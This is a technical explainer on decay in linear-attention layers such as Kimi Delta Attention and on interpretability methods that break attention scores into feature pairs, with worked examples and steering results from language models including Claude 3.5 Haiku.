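Suppose one step has passed, the two decays are 0.9 and 0.1, the query and the key are both (1, 1), and the value is (2, 3). With decay on the keys, both channels share the weight 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and the token contributes (2, 3). With decay on the values, the channels have weights 1.8 and 0.2, and the token contributes (3.6, 0.6). Mamba has a decay for every combination of channel and state number, so each channel has its own weight, as in the second case.

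*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, the most widely used design of this kind. The model combines these layers with ordinary attention and has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that it did better than a model with full attention given the same training, while storing up to 75% less data about earlier tokens.

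The decay in Kimi Delta Attention acts on the keys, so there is one weight per token and head, although the description "channel-wise" might suggest one per channel. The position of the decay in the formula depends on how the state matrix is stored. *SWGDN* (2026) puts the decay to the right of the state and SemiAnalysis puts it to the left, but SemiAnalysis stores the keys as rows, so the two formulas agree.

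The "delta" in the name refers to a correction. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) explains that before storing a value, the layer looks up what the memory already returns for the current key and writes only the difference. This correction also acts on the key side, so there is still one weight per token and head. But a later token can now reduce or cancel the weight of an earlier one with a similar key. If a text gives a password and later changes it, the second statement can remove the first from the memory.

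*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) adds a gate that multiplies each dimension of a token's value before the layer stores it. One can describe the result as a separate weight for each dimension, or just as well count the gate as part of the value and keep a single weight, because a token's weights across dimensions keep the same proportions for every query, as in the follow-up to DiSAN.

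Finer decay seems to help these models somewhat. *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention* (2025) reports that a vector of decays consistently does better than a single decay computed the same way, although a single decay computed differently can do better than the vector. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) has two further gates, and a model with 340 million parameters predicted text best when both gates had a separate value for each key channel. In the comparison by Cerruti and colleagues, Kimi Delta Attention reached the lowest loss among models of 350 million parameters, while a model with a single decay trained fastest.

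Very large models now use this design. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, in which 69 of 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps all 69. In its other 24 layers, each query attends to at most 2,048 selected tokens. A heatmap of those 24 layers would omit about three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens.

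## Splitting an attention score into pairs of features in language models

A property of the text seldom corresponds to a single channel, which limits what separate weights for each channel can show. Recent work on language models therefore divides attention by feature. It splits the attention score for two tokens, before softmax, into contributions that each come from one feature of the query token and one feature of the key token.

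### More features than dimensions

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, as the small networks of Elhage and colleagues did. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, describe a simple case in which a network must store 20 features in vectors of 10 numbers. After training, the features form ten pairs, each along one of ten perpendicular directions. A positive value along a direction indicates one feature of the pair, and a negative value indicates the other. If both occur at equal strength, they cancel, so the scheme works only for features that rarely occur together.

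These directions need not be the coordinate axes. In two dimensions, four features could point along (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) then have the same first coordinate, and only the second distinguishes them. Larger models crowd their features further. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron, a single coordinate inside a feed-forward network, that responds to both academic citations and Korean text.

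A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the features. It rewrites a hidden state x as

x = a₁f₁ + … + aₘfₘ + b + r

where each fᵢ is a learned direction, aᵢ is the strength of that feature in this token, b is a constant vector and r is the error, whatever the features miss. The number of features m is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. Training rewards a small error and few nonzero strengths. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The label is an interpretation, and nothing in the training guarantees that a feature stands for one thing.

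### From one score to a sum over pairs

If the query token has the hidden state x and the key token has y, the score is the dot product of the query W_Q x and the key W_K y, divided by √d. We can merge the two matrices into one fixed matrix, M = W_QᵀW_K/√d, and write the score as x · My. If the features of x have strengths aᵢ and those of y have strengths cⱼ, multiplying out gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢcⱼ(fᵢ · Mfⱼ) + terms that contain a constant or an error

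The head's weights and the feature directions determine the number fᵢ · Mfⱼ, while the feature strengths depend on the text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out all the pairs and constant terms. With 50 active features in each token, there are 2,500 feature pairs and 204 other terms. Many models rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so M depends on the distance between the tokens.

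In an invented example, a model reads "Anna smiled at Ben, and he smiled at" and must predict who comes next. The query token is the last "at", and the key token is "Ben". The fixed number is 1 for the pair "a person comes next" and "person's name", −1 for "the subject is male" and "male", and 0 for the other two pairs. The table gives each pair's contribution, with the strengths in brackets.

| Feature of "at" | "person's name" (2.5) | "male" (2) |
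|---|---|---|
| "a person comes next" (2) | 5 | 0 |
| "the subject is male" (1) | 0 | −2 |

The score is 5 − 2 = 3. A token with a single contribution of 3 would have the same score and the same shade in a heatmap. The feature pairs show that "Ben" matches well as a name but that the head partly suppresses it, presumably because Ben is the one smiling.

However, a correct total is no evidence that the head uses these features. We could also describe "at" with one feature and "Ben" with one feature, "male name", which gives a single pair worth 3. Both descriptions add up exactly, as would any other, but they predict different results when a feature is removed. If "male" is a separate feature that the head uses, removing it from the key should raise the score to 5. Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in their review of the field, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that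 such interventions are stronger evidence than attention maps or correlations.

### What a head matches and what it copies

The score depends only on the query and key matrices, while the value and output matrices alone determine what a token adds to the output once it has a weight. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and others treat these as two separate parts of a head, the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit. The framework is older than the methods for extracting features, but Chris Olah restated it in terms of features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). In the example, the pairs explain why a head attends to "Anna" more than to "Ben", but not what it copies, which might be the name, the fact that Anna is a woman, or almost nothing if the value vector is short.

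Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, illustrate the difference. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. At "Sally", an earlier head attends to the previous word and writes "the previous token was Aunt" into the hidden state. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches this feature, so "Sally" gets a large weight. The head then copies "Sally" to the current position, making it the likely next word. The heatmap has a dark cell linking the second "Aunt" to "Sally", but it does not show that the query matched information about the word before "Sally", or that an earlier head put that information there.

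The match can be looser than a repeated word. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, that attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The largest pair is a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copies the line break, so the model predicts that the line will end. The output-value part works as it does in literal induction, but the query-key part matches rhymes instead of words.

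### Four cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added feature pairs to an existing method for tracing predictions. That method links the features behind a prediction in a graph but holds the attention weights fixed. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the old graph showed that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but not why it attended there.

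*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), an earlier attempt to explain attention with such features, reported how single features help form an important query-key match. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each link in the graph, so they could select the heads that mattered and read their largest feature pairs. They tested the resulting explanations by strengthening or weakening features.

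| Task | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue "Aunt" with "Sally" | Remove "name of aunt or uncle" from the key side | The model predicts common names for aunts |
| Give the opposite of "petit" in French | Weaken "opposite" on the query side | "Grand" becomes much less likely, and "peu" and "faible" appear |
| Choose the year the Second World War ended | Weaken "correct answer" at option B and strengthen it at another option | The model's answer changes |
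| Say whether a banana is yellow | Weaken "yellow" and add "red" on the query side | "Yes" becomes "No" |

In the Aunt Sally case, the important heads combined two matches, a general one for names and a specific one for names of aunts and uncles. The experimenters changed the specific feature only where these heads compute their scores, so the model could still copy "Sally" if it attended there. The result is therefore good evidence about the query-key part. The experimenters had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, which they attribute to later heads compensating for the changed ones. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Kadem and Zheng warn of the same compensation in experiments that remove heads.

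When the text contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with "Aunt Mary", the single attention score combined at least two independent matches. "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" in the query matched its counterpart in the key, with little interaction between the two pairs.

Kamath and colleagues compared the banana prompt with one that calls a banana red, to which the model answers "No". In both, the features that led to the answer received their input from the token "banana", and this copied content was too similar to explain the different answers. What differed was which heads carried it. Concordance heads, as the researchers call them, attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the colour does not fit. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of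 the discordance heads, and pairing "red" with "banana" does the reverse. The model seems to check the stated colour directly, without first inferring that bananas are yellow and then comparing the colours.

The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The key feature represented the second number, and the query feature marked numbers separated by intervals of 5. Kamath and colleagues describe the attention and the feature pairs for these sums but report steering only on the banana prompt, so the evidence for the arithmetic case is weaker.

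### When the token label is the wrong clue

Feature pairs can also explain weights that make no sense from the words alone. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends between places and people. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in a remark about having had a laugh, with a weight of 0.87. The feature pair that contributed most to the score was "Ivory Coast" in the query and "Zambian" in the key. Another head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity earlier in the text.

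The researchers suspected that the head responds to a mismatch between places. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is in another country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended to the foreign city more than to any of the others. The head's matrices produce this effect directly. Before the head applies them, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. Afterwards, the country's query and its own cities' keys have an average cosine of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for foreign cities.

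In the original text, replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, as the hypothesis predicts. But the median weight with the other 51 African countries was only 0.27. A typical replacement therefore causes most of the same drop, and the mismatch with Zambia explains only part of the original weight. Luger and colleagues also found many examples in ordinary text that did not fit the pattern, and they think the pattern is only part of what the head does.

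Another head in the same model has three unrelated behaviours. It links the two fragments of a year, such as "1" and "776", links the fragments of long words, and links line breaks to earlier ones. The feature pairs for single years suggested a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The pairs described individual scores correctly but did not show where the behaviour stopped.

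### Directions from the weights

A score can also be split without an autoencoder. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms. Each term joins one direction u in the query token's space to one direction v in the key token's space, with a strength σ:

score = σ₁(x · u₁)(v₁ · y) + σ₂(x · u₂)(v₂ · y) + …

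In GPT-2 small, a head's matrix has at most 64 such terms. Franco and Crovella found that 20 or fewer usually accounted for a score, and often only two or three. They studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A head that attends to the previous token relied mainly on one term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, which makes sense because it has to compare the tokens in full.

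Their method of counting favors a small number of terms. It discards as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, so it never keeps a negative term. If the contributions of 5 and −2 in the earlier example were two such terms, the method would keep the 5 and discard the −2, which represents suppression. But this rule alone does not explain the small number of terms. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella later used a different measure of sparsity in another small model, Pythia-160M, and found that the scores were sparse in the model's real directions but not in randomly rotated ones.

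They also give a reason why these directions might correspond to features. They added an attention head to their 20-feature network and trained the head to respond when one feature was in the query token and another in the key token. The main pair of directions in the head's matrix lined up with those two features, which also became perpendicular to all the others. With 20 such feature pairs among 100 features, all the pairs lined up with directions in the same way. This shows that the correspondence can arise through training, but in a real language model the features are unknown, so the researchers could test only its consequences. A head's directions are also perpendicular to each other and limited in number, so if the head uses more features than it has dimensions, some features have to share directions.

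Franco and Crovella's interventions support the directions they found. They traced each important direction back to the earlier heads that had written along it, then removed that part of each earlier head's output. In almost all cases they tested, removing it weakened the model's preference for the right name, and doubling it instead strengthened that preference. These changes usually altered the length of the hidden state by less than 1%. The most frequent connections in their trace agreed moderately with a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. These connections included 69% of the circuit's heads, and 52% of the heads they included were in the circuit.

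Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature they expect to find. They compare how queries relate to keys that have the feature and to keys that lack it, and take the difference. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, they examined heads that pick the members of a category out of a list. One direction was enough for each of five categories, such as fruits or animals. When they swapped the coordinates of a fruit and an animal in the space formed by these five directions, much of the attention moved from one to the other, far more than with five random dimensions. Some attention did not move, so these heads must use other features too.

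They also gave the models lists such as "the jam is in box Z" and asked which box held the jam. The attention heads could find the box in two ways, by the word "jam" or by its place in the list. The place feature took up two or three dimensions, and the word feature took up nine or ten. Swapping both sets of coordinates moved most of the attention to another box, and swapping only one set moved less. In one example shown in the paper, the place feature added a lot to a wrong box's score, which would be hard to notice after softmax turned the total score into a weight. A considerable part of the scores came from neither feature. This method doesn't need an autoencoder, but it can find only features that the researcher already has in mind.

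### Softmax and the other tokens

Fully explaining one score does not explain the attention weight, because softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores. In the sentence about Anna and Ben, let "Anna" have a score of 5, "Ben" 3 and the first "smiled" 0, and ignore the remaining tokens. The weights are 0.876, 0.119 and 0.006. Removing the contribution of −2 from the score for "Ben" raises that score to 5 and lowers the weight on "Anna" to 0.498, although none of the pairs for "Anna" have changed. The head therefore attends to "Anna" partly because "Ben" is suppressed. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they can find such effects only by inspecting other tokens manually.

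*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) includes the softmax. Its method, ACC++, starts with every combination of an earlier component and a direction in the head's matrix. It removes the most important combinations one by one, recomputing the whole row of weights each time, until the weight being explained falls below a threshold. The removed combinations count as the cause of the weight. Repeating this for each head produces a circuit for a single prompt. The table compares ACC++ on the Mary and John task with the previous version, which used scores before the softmax.

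| Model | Connections, previous version | Connections, ACC++ | Share with an interpretable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The new version also defines its candidates more narrowly, so not all of the reduction comes from the softmax. The test in the last column is lenient. A language model wrote a description of each connection from texts where the connection was strong, and the description passed if a judging model matched it to such texts significantly more often than to random ones. Even so, more than two thirds of the descriptions failed in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

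The circuits show that one head can produce the same result from different input features. In GPT-2 small, the same head copies the right name whether it comes first or second in the opening pair. For "Jack and Kelly", where the answer is "Kelly", the head's input included a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair". The input instead included more general features of sentence structure for "Justin and Daniel", where the answer is "Justin". A heatmap would show a large weight on the right name in both cases.

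In Gemma-2 2B, the method traced how the model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A feed-forward network in layer 17 adds a feature to "is" that makes a head in the next layer match geographic associations at "Dallas". The head then moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The trace stops at feed-forward networks, so it doesn't explain why layer 17 added the feature. Removing selected signals often changed performance on the Mary and John task, which confirms that many of them matter. However, the descriptions of the signals come from a language model's judgement.

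### One attention map per feature

An attention head is sometimes the wrong unit to analyse, because one head may combine several behaviours, like the one that links years, words and line breaks, and several heads may share one behaviour, which He and colleagues call attention superposition. They trained a replacement for each attention layer, called Lorsa, in which every head writes along only one direction. In Pythia-160M, the replacement for a 12-head layer has about 6,000 heads, of which 64 are active for any token. In Llama 3.1-8B, the replacement for a 32-head layer has about 32,000 heads, with 128 active.

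Each of these small heads has an attention map for a single output feature, much as per-dimension attention has a map for a single coordinate. Each head outputs one number, so He and colleagues can show each token's contribution (its weight times its value) rather than only its weight. One head in the Pythia replacement performs induction only for the word "you", and its behaviour comes almost equally from two heads of the original model. About a quarter of the small heads combine several original heads.

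For "36+62=" in Llama 3.1-8B, three small heads carry information about 36 to the end of the sum. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other heads do the same for 62. The researchers found heads for such tasks by removing each head's output and measuring the effect. This tests the replacement heads, and the original model may divide the work differently.

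Many small heads also share the same attention map, because they use the same queries and keys in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. This leaves 96 different sets of attention weights per layer in Pythia and 256 in Llama. When He and colleagues tried smaller queries and keys, the replacement became much less accurate. Most of the small heads were also never active. In automated tests of how well a description predicts when a unit is active, Lorsa did better than a sparse autoencoder in six comparisons, worse in three and about equally well in 15.

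### Error terms and too many pairs

Every decomposition leaves something out, and the missing part appears as error terms that have no readable label. Kamath and colleagues reached such terms when they tried to trace how the model recognised 1945 as the correct answer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures how much of a graph is affected using the replacement score, which is the share of the influence on a prediction that passes through no error term. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports scores above 80% for GPT-2, so up to a fifth of the influence passed through at least one error term. Better training raises the score only gradually. The best of the four methods in *Cross-Layer TopK* scored 0.04 higher than a comparable one. The errors may also have a common cause, since He and colleagues found that Lorsa and sparse autoencoders tend to fail on the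 same tokens and in similar directions.

The number of pairs is another obstacle. Luger and colleagues used 10 million features, which makes 100 trillion possible pairs for every head. Only features active in a given text contribute to its scores, but with 50 active features per token, a text of 1,000 tokens still has about 1.25 billion pairs per head. Researchers read only the few largest pairs for selected tokens, and many smaller contributions could together outweigh them.

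One remedy is to train the model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* did with GPT-2. Accounting for 90% of the attention's effect on a link between two features then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. However, the explanation applies to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

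### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Some researchers doubt that autoencoders find the features a model uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella object that autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and learn only from hidden states, ignoring the weights that act on those states. Franco, Rohr and colleagues add that the same hidden states may allow several sets of features (a problem of identifiability) and that repeated training may not find the same set (a problem of stability).

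Related doubts concern transcoders, which use sparse features to imitate a feed-forward network. A February 2026 post on GreaterWrong, a forum mirror, is titled *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, transcoders mostly recover units the model already had. This does not make the dimensions of a hidden state good units, because they lack the special role that an activation function gives to individual neurons.

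Defenders can point to practical success. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool", and Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced circuit tracing with attention on Neuronpedia, a public site for inspecting features. The steering results in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a better defense. Under the standard in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a change to the replacement should have the same effect as the corresponding change to the original model. Kamath and colleagues changed the original model, and its answers changed as the feature pairs predicted. If "name of aunt or uncle" had been an arbitrary direction, removing it from the keys would probably not have left the model guessing the names of other aunts. But success with a few chosen features doesn't show that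 the other millions are equally meaningful, or rule out that a different set would have predicted the same changes.
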